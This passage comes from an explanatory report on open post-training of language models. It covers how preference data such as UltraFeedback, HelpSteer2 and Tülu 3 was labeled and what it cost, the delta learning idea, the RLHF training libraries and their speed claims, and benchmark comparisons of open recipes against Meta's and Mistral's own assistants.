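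GPT-4's judgments are reasonably close to people's. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. But GPT-4 is a weaker judge where errors can be hard to notice. For reasoning questions, an expert worked out the correct answers, and the students' verdicts matched them better than GPT-4's did.

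The labels also created a legal problem. Several providers' terms of use forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models, and a GPT-4 score is an output. Wang and colleagues conclude that a company takes a legal risk if it trains its own language model on UltraFeedback or Nectar, another preference dataset made with GPT-4. They say such datasets are often limited to academic or non-commercial use. A permissive license on the dataset doesn't remove the risk, because the dataset's creators can't waive OpenAI's terms. Whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the file is a separate legal question.

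The Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3 despite the restriction, but its own tests suggest that a closed judge was no longer necessary by then. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average test score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.2 with those of the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. In 2023 there was no open-weight judge of that quality, so UltraFeedback depended on a closed model, and part of whatever it contributed to open-weight models came from OpenAI.

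### What human labels cost

Nvidia built HelpSteer2 to get labels without those restrictions. More than 95% of its prompts come from ShareGPT. The team kept the users' messages but discarded ChatGPT's replies, replacing them in longer conversations with replies from a model Nvidia had trained on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF. Of the answers to be judged, 86% came from Nvidia's own models, 8% from Mixtral, an open-weight model, and 6% from human writers.

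About 1,000 people in the United States, hired through the labeling company Scale AI, rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. If they disagreed strongly, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three ratings closest to one another. Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset had used one rater per answer.

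Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, then to 0.791 after they discarded the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points. The last gain came from discarding disagreements, so it doesn't show that anyone judged better. Discarding those samples also removes prompts on which people may legitimately disagree.

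Human labels are expensive mainly because so much of the work is discarded. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 rated answers with three ratings each, or about 64,000 ratings. Scale AI and Nvidia discarded about half of all ratings, so the annotators must have produced around 128,000, or 12 for every finished pair. Assuming that a rating takes five minutes and labor costs $20 an hour, a pair costs roughly $20 and the whole dataset a little over $200,000, not counting the two human reviews of each rating. The real figures could be well above or below this. Only 7,221 training pairs were usable for DPO, because in the others both answers had the same helpfulness score.

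By comparison, GPT-4 could score all four answers to an UltraFeedback prompt with one request per aspect. That makes about 256,000 requests for the entire dataset, plus as many again for the critiques, with no annotators to recruit or train. A university group can afford this more easily than it can hire 1,000 people. HelpSteer2's human labels did help, however. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on its 10,000 pairs picked the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2's answers were also newer and better, so the labels don't explain the whole difference.

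Nathan Lambert said in 2026 that no open model had come with both human preference data and the method used to collect it. Taken literally, this seems wrong, because Nvidia published HelpSteer2, the full instructions to its annotators, and the weights of a reward model trained on the data. The statement is easier to defend if "model" means a finished assistant, since a reward model only scores answers. It is certainly true of Lambert's own Tülu 3, whose general preference labels came from GPT-4o.

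### The Tülu 3 pairs

Lambert and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's design, but with a pool of 22 newer models and with GPT-4o scoring the same four aspects. For some prompts, one of the answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. This restores a little of what Anthropic's weekly loop provided, because the judgments cover the kinds of mistakes the model in training makes. In their tests, including such answers improved the trained model.

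| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data, with answers from other models | 96,911 | 8B and 70B |
| WildChat conversations not used in SFT | 82,783 | 70B only |
| Older SFT prompts with an added constraint | 65,530 | 8B and 70B |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 8B and 70B |
| Machine-written prompts with constraints | 19,890 | 8B only |
| SFT data, with one answer from Tülu 3 itself | 19,444 | 8B and 70B |
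| WildChat conversations used in SFT | 17,207 | 8B and 70B |
| WildChat prompts that already contain a constraint | 10,792 | 8B and 70B |

The rows add up to 354,192, but neither of these two models trained on all of them. The 8B model used 271,409 pairs and the 70B model 334,302.

The 19,890 machine-written prompts did not need a judge, because GPT-4o wrote each rejected answer for a looser version of the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of the moon landing in exactly three paragraphs, and the dataset already has an answer that complies. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt to allow any number of paragraphs, then answers the new version in five. That answer breaks the original three-paragraph limit, so it becomes the rejected one.

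Lambert and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in place of ShareGPT. Users had posted the ShareGPT conversations without agreeing to have them released as a dataset or used in training, and most researchers work with a copy of uncertain origin. Lambert and colleagues therefore removed the ShareGPT prompts from UltraFeedback. They also left HelpSteer2, which contains ShareGPT prompts, out of the final mix, although it had worked well enough to appear in some of their earlier experiments. Nvidia had already deleted ChatGPT's replies from the ShareGPT conversations it used, to avoid licensing trouble with the model's provider, but the people who typed the prompts still hadn't consented to this use.

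### Delta learning: weak answers in the right order

UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 both rely on strong models to write the answers and on a strong model to judge them. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, argue that this is mostly unnecessary. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than the quality of the better one.

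The experiment used an 8B Tülu 3 model that scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The training answers came from two smaller Llama 3 models, one with 3 billion parameters that scored 75.7% and one with 1 billion that scored 44.4%.

| Further training of the 8B model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3% |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4% |
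| DPO, with 3B answers chosen and 1B answers rejected | 81.5% |

The student got worse when trained to imitate either small model, but improved when trained to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's. This is partly because SFT trains the student to copy an answer, errors included, while DPO only widens the gap in probability between the two answers. Flaws that both small models share appear on both sides and largely cancel out, leaving what the 3B model does better, such as skipping fewer steps. The student can then go further in that direction than the 3B model does. It finished almost six points above the better of the two small models, which imitation alone would not explain.

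"Weak" needs some qualification here, because the 3B model scored almost the same as the student on this test. The experiment doesn't show that a student can learn from two models that are both much weaker than it is, and the scores cover only one student and one kind of problem.

Preference pairs can also be labeled without a judge if the larger of two related models usually writes the better answer. Geng and Lambert propose a recipe that always marks the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and the answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. Some of these labels will be wrong, since the smaller model sometimes does better. But labeling takes no work beyond generating the answers, and it doesn't require a closed model.

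The Allen Institute for AI used the idea in Olmo 3, its fully open model family of late 2025. The team added weak models to the pool that supplied answers for judging, and used the worst answer as the rejected one instead of drawing it at random. In the vitamin D example, the rejected answer would always be Falcon's. The team also added pairs labeled by model size alone. SmolLM3, another small open model, ended up with a similar arrangement.

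Using answers from other models has side effects that benchmarks may miss. The problems Geng and Lambert list from this work include the sentence "My name is ChatGPT" and versions naming DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Leaked questions and doubtful labels

UltraFeedback's clearest fault is that it contains a benchmark, TruthfulQA. Cui and colleagues included every question from it and planned to have GPT-4 judge honesty with the help of the reference answers. A model trained on the resulting pairs has seen the questions and may have absorbed some of the answers, so a high TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that it is truthful. Cui and colleagues did check for overlap with the three chat tests they used, removed 48 matching items, and advised others to check the data against the tests they use. The Tülu 3 team removed the TruthfulQA questions before using the data.

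Wrong labels are harder to count, because someone has to decide what the right label was. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had an independent reward model score both answers in every pair of five open datasets. In UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 data and two others, it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth dataset, which consists of programming tasks, perhaps because syntax errors are easier to recognize than small differences in helpfulness.

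That doesn't mean a fifth or more of the labels are wrong, because reward models make many mistakes themselves. The best one that Cui and colleagues trained agreed with human choices only 71% of the time on average. Many of the disputed pairs are probably close calls, like the 0.25-point gap between Llama's answer and GPT-4's. Djuhera and colleagues still found that filtering helped. They used the reward scores and ratings of the prompts to select a mixture from all five datasets. This mixture was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and gave better results on key benchmarks.

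Preference training can also tolerate many bad labels. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random before training reward models. Among those built from Llama 2 7B, the model trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% of its best accuracy, and the one trained on HH-RLHF kept 79%. Random errors like these partly cancel out. But if GPT-4 consistently prefers longer answers, the resulting errors don't cancel out, and training on more of its labels reinforces that preference.

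## The libraries: what the software does and what it saves

A team also needs software to train a model on any of these datasets. A DPO program can be fairly simple, so most of the engineering in the open libraries has gone into reducing the computing resources that PPO and its successors need.

### One PPO iteration

A PPO run repeats the same cycle until the developer stops it. In one cycle, the software might draw a batch of 1,024 prompts, including the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

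1. A sampling engine, which is a program built for fast text generation, holds a copy of the model in training and writes an answer to each prompt.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and scores it. Say the moon answer gets 1.2.
3. The frozen reference model computes the probability of every token in the answer. The software compares these figures with the trained model's own and subtracts the KL penalty, say 0.2, which leaves 1.0.
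4. A fourth model, the critic, estimates the reward to expect on this prompt. If the estimate was 0.6, the answer has an advantage of 0.4, so it turned out better than expected. (Real implementations estimate an advantage for every token.)
5. PPO makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value at sampling time, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction, which is known as clipping. The critic also trains, so that its estimates keep up with the model.
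6. The software copies the new weights to the sampling engine, and the next batch begins.

The reference model and the reward model only read text, so the GPUs need to hold just their weights. The model in training and the critic also need room for gradients, which tell the software how to change each parameter, and for the optimizer's records. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, the paper that introduced the verl library, use 2 bytes for each weight and 4 bytes for each gradient and optimizer value. Their optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages per parameter, and this kind of training normally adds a full-precision copy of the parameter. That comes to 18 bytes for every parameter in training and 2 for every frozen one. With four models of 7 billion parameters each, the total is 280 GB:

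| Model | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 14 GB | 28 GB | 84 GB | 126 GB |
| Critic | 14 GB | 28 GB | 84 GB | 126 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | – | – | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | – | – | 14 GB |

The Nvidia A100s in the tests have 80 GB each, so this job needs at least four of them, not counting the memory for text. A separate sampling engine needs another 14 GB for its copy of the weights. Libraries work within each GPU's limit by splitting the models across GPUs or moving some data to ordinary computer memory, which is slower.

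Newer methods need fewer models. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many reasoning models use, has no critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Most versions then rescale these numbers. When a program checks the answers, the reward model is also unnecessary, and the total falls from 280 GB to 140 GB. However, GRPO requires more sampling, because every prompt needs a group of answers.

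### Why sampling takes so long

A model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one. In the update step, the answer already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel.

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open libraries, estimates how long sampling takes in a typical GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight answers to each. An Nvidia H100 running a 7B model generates about 6,000 tokens a second across all the answers in progress. If the 512 answers have 2,000 tokens each, sampling takes about 3 minutes on one GPU. With reasoning chains of 32,000 tokens it takes about 45 minutes, and with a 32B model and chains of the same length it takes 3.7 hours. These estimates assume that the GPU stays full, but in practice a few very long answers often delay the whole batch.

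The measured share of time spent on sampling varies a lot. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) timed an iteration of 1,024 prompts with a 7B model. Sampling took 263 of the 471 seconds, or 56%, while training took 171, scoring 33 and copying the weights 4. A separate profile in the same paper puts sampling at 80%. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same library, says that sampling often takes more than 90% of the time for long reasoning chains.

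In Tülu 3's largest run, at 405 billion parameters, training took longer than sampling. Each step spent about 550 seconds on sampling, 25 on copying the weights and 1,500 on training, even though Lambert and colleagues gave sampling only 16 of their 256 GPUs. The model's answers were at most 1,024 tokens long. Sampling is therefore the bottleneck mainly for models that reason at length, the kind most leading developers have trained since late 2024.

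### The DPO loop and the Tülu 3 bills

A DPO program reads finished preference pairs from disk, so it needs no sampling engine, reward model or critic. It loads only the model being trained and its reference model. By the same arithmetic, training a 7B model with DPO takes 140 GB of memory, half as much as with PPO.

Lambert and colleagues reduced memory use further for their 70B model. The standard implementation, in Hugging Face's TRL library, keeps the reference model on the GPUs throughout training. Because neither the reference model nor the answers change, Lambert and colleagues computed its probabilities once, stored them, and removed the model, which freed about 140 GB. The standard implementation also runs the chosen and rejected answers through the model together, which doubles the batch. Lambert and colleagues ran the two sets separately, which lowered peak memory again. Training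 losses were nearly identical with and without the two changes, so the changes don't appear to harm training.

They also published running times for most stages of the project. The GPU-hours in the table are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours.

| Tülu 3 run | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, in a comparison with PPO | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| PPO, in the same comparison | 16 | 28 | 448 |
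| Final DPO, 8B | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Final DPO, 70B | 64 | 19 | 1,216 |
| Final RLVR, 8B | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Final RLVR, 70B | 48 | 60 | 2,880 |
| Final RLVR, 405B | 256 | 46 | 11,776 |

PPO used 14 times as much compute as DPO in the direct comparison and scored slightly lower. Lambert and colleagues had not tuned PPO, and they think more tuning or compute could have raised its score, but the result is still a good reason for a small team to start with DPO.

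At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the final 8B RLVR run would cost about $1,300 and the 405B run about $29,000. That is cheap compared with pretraining, but it excludes the many earlier trial runs. The 405B run lasted only 75 steps. Its sampling, copying and training times add up to about 43 hours, close to the actual 46. The software was supposed to sample and train at the same time, so either the overlap saved little time at this size or restarts used up the time it saved. Lambert and colleagues report that hardware failures and communication timeouts forced them to restart runs.

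### What each library added

TRL is the oldest of the main libraries and the easiest to start with. It runs on a single GPU, loads models and datasets straight from Hugging Face's website, and by March 2026 supported more than 75 post-training methods, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). The company's Alignment Handbook supplies the scripts and settings for complete runs, including the one that produced Zephyr. TRL had 3 million downloads a month, compared with about 100,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. These figures exaggerate the difference in use because automated systems account for many downloads of any popular package, and verl has more GitHub stars than TRL. But two other popular fine-tuning tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on TRL, so many people use it indirectly.

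Early libraries were slow at PPO with large models. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) sped up sampling and reported 1.4 to 10.5 times the throughput of a plain Hugging Face setup on several GPUs. It kept all four models used in PPO on the same GPUs, which left little memory for sampling.

OpenRLHF puts the models on separate GPUs and combines three existing programs. Ray assigns the models to machines and coordinates them, vLLM does the sampling, and DeepSpeed does the training. vLLM matters most for speed. While a model generates text, the GPU stores intermediate results for every earlier token. vLLM packs these into memory with less than 4% waste, so the GPU can generate more answers at once. In the 2024 tests, OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that Hu and colleagues had tuned themselves. At 7B, training alone was slower than in DeepSpeed-Chat (171 seconds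 against 126), so all of the gain came from the other stages.

verl, which came from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, deals with a problem that this separation creates. If sampling and training use different GPUs, the software has to move 140 GB of weights in every iteration of a 70B model, and Sheng and colleagues cite a case where this took up to 36% of the time. verl can keep both stages on the same GPUs and rearrange the weights between them. It can also choose the layout for a given cluster automatically. On clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs, putting all the models together was fastest, while larger clusters often did better with some of them apart. A single control program directs the whole cycle, so a researcher can write a new algorithm in a few lines without touching the code that splits models across GPUs.

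open-instruct is the Allen Institute for AI's training code for Tülu 3, and it is a good example of one open project building on another. Lambert and colleagues took their way of allocating models to GPUs from existing libraries such as OpenRLHF, and they also used Ray and vLLM. They then let sampling and training run at the same time.

By March 2026, all 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey worked asynchronously, with one group of GPUs generating answers while another trained on answers generated earlier. The training GPUs periodically send new weights to the generating GPUs. Hugging Face carried out the survey because its own library, TRL, did not yet work this way. The drawback is that answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and too much delay can harm training. open-instruct handles this by always training on the second-newest batch. Other libraries discard old answers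 or reduce their influence on training. PipelineRL goes furthest by swapping in new weights between two tokens, so the beginning and end of an answer can come from different versions of the model.

### How far to trust the speed-ups

Nearly all the published measurements come from the developers of one of the libraries in the comparison, and the developer's own library usually wins.

| Measured in | Faster system | Baseline | Reported speed-up |
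|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSpeed-Chat* | DeepSpeed-Chat | Plain Hugging Face setup | 1.4–10.5× |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | OpenRLHF | Tuned DeepSpeed-Chat | 1.8–2.5× |
| Sheng and colleagues | verl | DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67× on average |
| Sheng and colleagues | verl | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25× on average |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | OpenRLHF 0.8.5 | verl 0.4.0 | 1.22–1.68× |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | OpenRLHF | TRL | 3.1× |

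verl and OpenRLHF each beat the other in their own papers. Both results could be correct, because the versions, the hardware and the tasks were different. Sheng and colleagues used up to 128 GPUs and made every answer exactly 1,024 tokens long, so that libraries without a good way of handling unequal lengths would not be at a disadvantage. Real answers vary in length, so this leaves out part of the problem. Their lead over OpenRLHF was also much smaller, at 1.68 times, when they trained a 7B model with PPO on all 128 GPUs.

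In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that OpenRLHF had an average speed-up of 1.68 for a 14B model over four answer lengths, but their published times for that model give no ratio above 1.56. Those times give averages of about 1.15 for the 1.5B model, 1.18 for 7B and 1.39 for 14B. OpenRLHF was still faster in all 12 tests, but by less than the paper claims. The paper also reports a 3.6-fold lead over DeepSpeed-Chat, whose time of 855.09 seconds is identical to the 2024 result. It seems that nobody reran DeepSpeed-Chat, and that the lead grew because OpenRLHF improved.

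The evidence for asynchronous training is similar. *DORA* (2026) reports up to 2.12 times the overall speed of synchronous training on open benchmarks, with equally good convergence. Red Hat (2025) compared its own asynchronous library with TRL and verl. The nearest thing to an independent test comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that ran open frameworks on open models. It concluded that efficiency depends mostly on matching the trainers' speed to the samplers'. If so, dividing GPUs badly between training and sampling could reduce efficiency more than choosing the slower of two good libraries.

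### Cheaper training or better models?

A library that runs the same algorithm twice as fast should produce the same model at half the cost. It leads to a better model only if the developer would otherwise have stopped training early, used a smaller model or chosen a weaker method.

Lambert and colleagues ran out of compute at step 75 of Tülu 3 405B's RLVR training. The model's MATH score had risen by more than 5 points in the first 25 steps and was still rising. Software twice as fast would have allowed about 150 steps on the same budget, though nobody knows how much more the score would have risen. The choice of library also limited model size. In 2024, Hu and colleagues listed full PPO training of a 70B model as something OpenRLHF could do and TRL could not, so switching from TRL to OpenRLHF would have let a team use PPO at that size.

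DAPO, a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how much the training method can matter when the software and base model stay the same. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model with verl and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached 30 points and DAPO reached 50. DeepSeek had reported 47 for its own reinforcement learning on the same base model, with about twice as many training steps as DAPO. When the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so one of DAPO's changes is to replace such problems with others until the batch is full.

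The verl library helped other people get those 20 points, though none of the gain came from faster software. The DAPO team released its code and data with the paper, so anyone with enough GPUs could repeat or change the run. Within the year OpenRLHF supported DAPO as well, and Hu and colleagues used it for their speed tests. A library can therefore raise capability indirectly by turning a published method into something another team can run. The DAPO result is weaker evidence of what outsiders can achieve with these tools, because ByteDance also develops verl.

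Libraries also contain many small implementation choices that a paper may never mention, and a mistake in one of them can spoil a run without crashing it. Lambert and colleagues give the example of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and which many programs use by default. PPO computes each token's probability once after sampling and again at the update, and before the first update the two numbers should be equal. With dropout on, they could differ so much that PPO clips every token and the model learns nothing from the batch. The sampling engine and the training program can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token because they do their arithmetic differently.

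The code that grades the answers can matter just as much. Lambert and colleagues found that models often solved a MATH problem but wrote the answer in the wrong format, so the grader marked it wrong. When they made the grader look for the answer in three ways instead of one, some scores rose by up to 10 points with no change to the model. They used the same grading logic to assign rewards during RLVR, so the stricter grader would also have counted some correct solutions as failures during training.

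## Open recipes tested against the developer's own on the same base model

Some developers release both a base model and an assistant they made from it. An outside team can then apply an open recipe to the same base model and compare the two assistants. Both started from the same weights, so any difference in scores comes from post-training, luck, or the choice of tests.

Mistral AI and Meta have both released base models along with their own assistants trained from them. Open recipes applied to the same base models have roughly matched the developers' own, and have beaten them on some average scores. But much of that lead comes from chat tests judged by a GPT-4 model. Meta's assistant did better than one open team's model on tests the team had set aside during development.

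### Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct

The Hugging Face team behind Zephyr started from Mistral 7B in 2023. Mistral AI had already made its own assistant from that base, Mistral-Instruct.

Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of it made capitalization mistakes and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

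| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| After SFT and one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Zephyr (SFT and three passes of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 6.84 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.37% |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.28% |

After SFT alone, the open model was 0.20 points behind Mistral-Instruct on MT-Bench. One pass of DPO put it 0.16 ahead, and the final model was 0.50 ahead. Mistral-Instruct trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1.10 points, so the open recipe closed a little under half of that distance:

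$$\frac{7.34-6.84}{7.94-6.84}=\frac{0.50}{1.10}\approx 45\%$$

The same calculation gives these shares for the other starting points and for GPT-4:

| Step | Share of the distance to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share of the distance to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From the SFT model to one pass of DPO | 28% | 15% |
| From the SFT model to Zephyr | 54% | 30% |
| From Mistral-Instruct to Zephyr | 45% | 23% |

These shares are probably too high, because GPT-4 judged both chat tests and had also labeled Zephyr's preference pairs. Tunstall and colleagues call the use of GPT-4 as a judge their main limitation. They also compared different numbers of training passes on MT-Bench itself, so part of the rise from 7.00 to 7.34 may come from picking the run that scored best. On AlpacaEval, the first pass of DPO added only 0.42 points, well within the margin of error.

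Mistral-Instruct was also not a very strong baseline. Tunstall and colleagues list it in one table as a model trained with SFT only, and leave its training method blank in another. If it had no preference training, the comparison shows that SFT plus DPO beat Mistral's SFT, but not that an open recipe beat the best a developer could do.

Zephyr also led on tests that need no judge. It scored 61.4 to Mistral-Instruct's 55.4 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 62.0 to 54.5 on ARC, a set of school science questions. So its advantage was not limited to GPT-4's ratings. But the comparison leaves out the base model, so we can't tell from these figures whether Zephyr's training improved the model or Mistral AI's training damaged it.

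Zephyr remained weak in mathematics and coding, though preference training could help with simple arithmetic. In one example, a startup spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and the DPO model gave the correct answer, $12,000. Tunstall and colleagues say they picked this example because it shows the method at its best.

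A second round of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers alone lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19. Running DPO on the same dataset instead raised the score from 6.64 to 7.00, so the gain depended on comparing those answers with worse ones.

### Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat

Llama 2 Chat was harder to beat, because Meta had trained it with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 6.86 on MT-Bench and 92.66% on AlpacaEval. In 2023, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 2 from the same Llama 2 base models, using SFT followed by DPO on UltraFeedback.

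Lambert and colleagues later judged that Tülu 2 and Zephyr had done well on chat tests such as AlpacaEval but were still behind on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval. The scores that Tunstall and colleagues collected for two other assistants built on Llama 2 70B are consistent with this. WizardLM scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, and Xwin-LM, which used PPO with AI feedback, won 95.57% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, both beat Meta's own assistant, Llama 2 Chat, which had been trained with expensive human feedback. But neither did better on MMLU, which tests knowledge. Xwin-LM and Llama 2 Chat both scored about 69.8, and WizardLM was about five points lower.

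Lambert and colleagues also measured how well the 2023 data worked with newer base models. They trained Llama 3 models on either the Tülu 2 SFT data or the new Tülu 3 SFT data, and averaged each model's results on 12 tests.

| Size | Tülu 2 SFT data | Tülu 3 SFT data | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 48.3 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 63.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 |

At 8B, the model trained on the old Tülu 2 data scored 14.6 points below Meta's assistant, and training on the new data recovered 11.8 of those points. At 70B, it recovered 9.0 of 10.5. Better example answers therefore closed more than 80% of the gap before any preference training. The comparison is a little unfair to Tülu 2, since its full recipe included DPO and Meta's assistant had gone through all of Meta's post-training. Even so, the gain from the new SFT data was two to three times the later gain from DPO.

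### Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct

The most detailed test of this kind used the full Tülu 3 recipe. Lambert and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes and published scores for every stage.

| Size | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (final) | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

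The averages cover 12 tests at 8B and 70B, and 10 at 405B. (The 8B SFT model scores 60.6 here and 60.1 in the earlier comparison, mainly because the paper gives two different MMLU scores for it.)

Judging by these averages alone, the open model was 1.5 to 2.3 points behind Meta's after SFT at every size, and DPO put it slightly ahead. RLVR then added 0.4 points at 8B, nothing at 70B and 1.1 at 405B.

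The final 405B Tülu 3 model also came close to GPT-4o, averaging 80.7 to GPT-4o's 81.6. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct averaged 79.0, so Tülu 3 closed about 65% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4o.

Hermes 3, which Nous Research trained from the same base models as Meta's assistants, averaged 68.5 at 70B and 73.5 at 405B, more than five points below Meta's assistants at both sizes. Nvidia instead made its 70B Nemotron model by continuing to train Meta's finished assistant. Nemotron scored 66.1 on AlpacaEval 2, twice the score of Llama 3.1 Instruct, but its overall average was 72.0, about two points below Llama 3.1 Instruct's. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in these comparisons come from models that failed to follow a test's required format. Some of the difference may therefore reflect formatting more than ability.

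### Where Tülu 3's lead comes from

An average gives every test the same weight, so one large change can dominate it. At 8B, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 33.5, a gain of 21.1 points. The gains and losses on all 12 tests add up to 49.3 points, so AlpacaEval supplied

$$\frac{33.5-12.4}{49.3}=\frac{21.1}{49.3}\approx 43\%$$

of the improvement. At 70B its share was 54%, and at 405B it was 89%. Part of the increase comes from the test suite, because the 405B models did not take TruthfulQA, on which DPO had helped the smaller models a lot. On the ten tests that all three sizes took, the shares are 54%, 68% and 89%. The larger the model, the more the benefit of DPO was concentrated in this one chat test.

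The final lead over Meta is even more concentrated. The table shows Tülu 3's score minus that of Llama 3.1 Instruct.

| Test | What it measures | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat, judged by a model | +10.3 | +16.4 | +12.9 |
| Safety (six tests) | Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones | +10.3 | +11.8 | −0.1 |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | +8.9 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
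| MATH | Competition mathematics | +1.2 | +6.6 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +4.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| IFEval | Obeying exact constraints | +1.8 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reasoning problems | −2.9 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | −3.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | −2.4 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ | The same, with stricter checks | −3.7 | −1.5 | +2.6 |
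| DROP | Reading comprehension | +1.1 | −2.7 | – |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | −0.1 | +0.8 | – |
| Average | | +2.1 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Average without AlpacaEval 2 and safety | | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

At 70B, Tülu 3's whole lead came from AlpacaEval and safety, and it was 0.3 points behind on average on the other ten tests. The smaller model led by 0.5 points on those ten tests, but only because of PopQA. At 405B, safety made no difference and AlpacaEval accounted for about three quarters of the lead.

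The 70B result depends on which BigBench-Hard scores are used. Another table in the same paper gives lower scores, 73.8 instead of 83.0 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 82.0 instead of 85.0 for Tülu 3. With those scores, Tülu 3 would be 0.3 points ahead on the ten tests instead of 0.3 behind. Either way, the two assistants perform about equally outside chat and safety.

The safety lead has little to do with preference data. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of the SFT data, the 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's 75.2. DPO lowered the score of the model trained with those examples from 93.1 to 87.2. Two of the six safety tests come from the same projects as some of the safety training data. The test questions are separate from the training examples, but a model trained on similar material has an advantage.

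Luck could also account for a lead of this size. Lambert and colleagues ran the 70B SFT stage three times, changing only the random seed, and got averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. They kept the best run, which beat the worst by 2.6 points, more than the final lead over Meta. At 8B, five runs differed by only 0.3 points, so luck is a less likely explanation there.

### The tests the Tülu 3 team had set aside

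A team that checks its progress on the same tests for months will tend to choose data and settings that suit those tests. Lambert and colleagues therefore set aside seven other tests and did not look at their scores on these until they had finished the models.

| Test set aside | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 35.7 | 28.8 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
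| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 44.3 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
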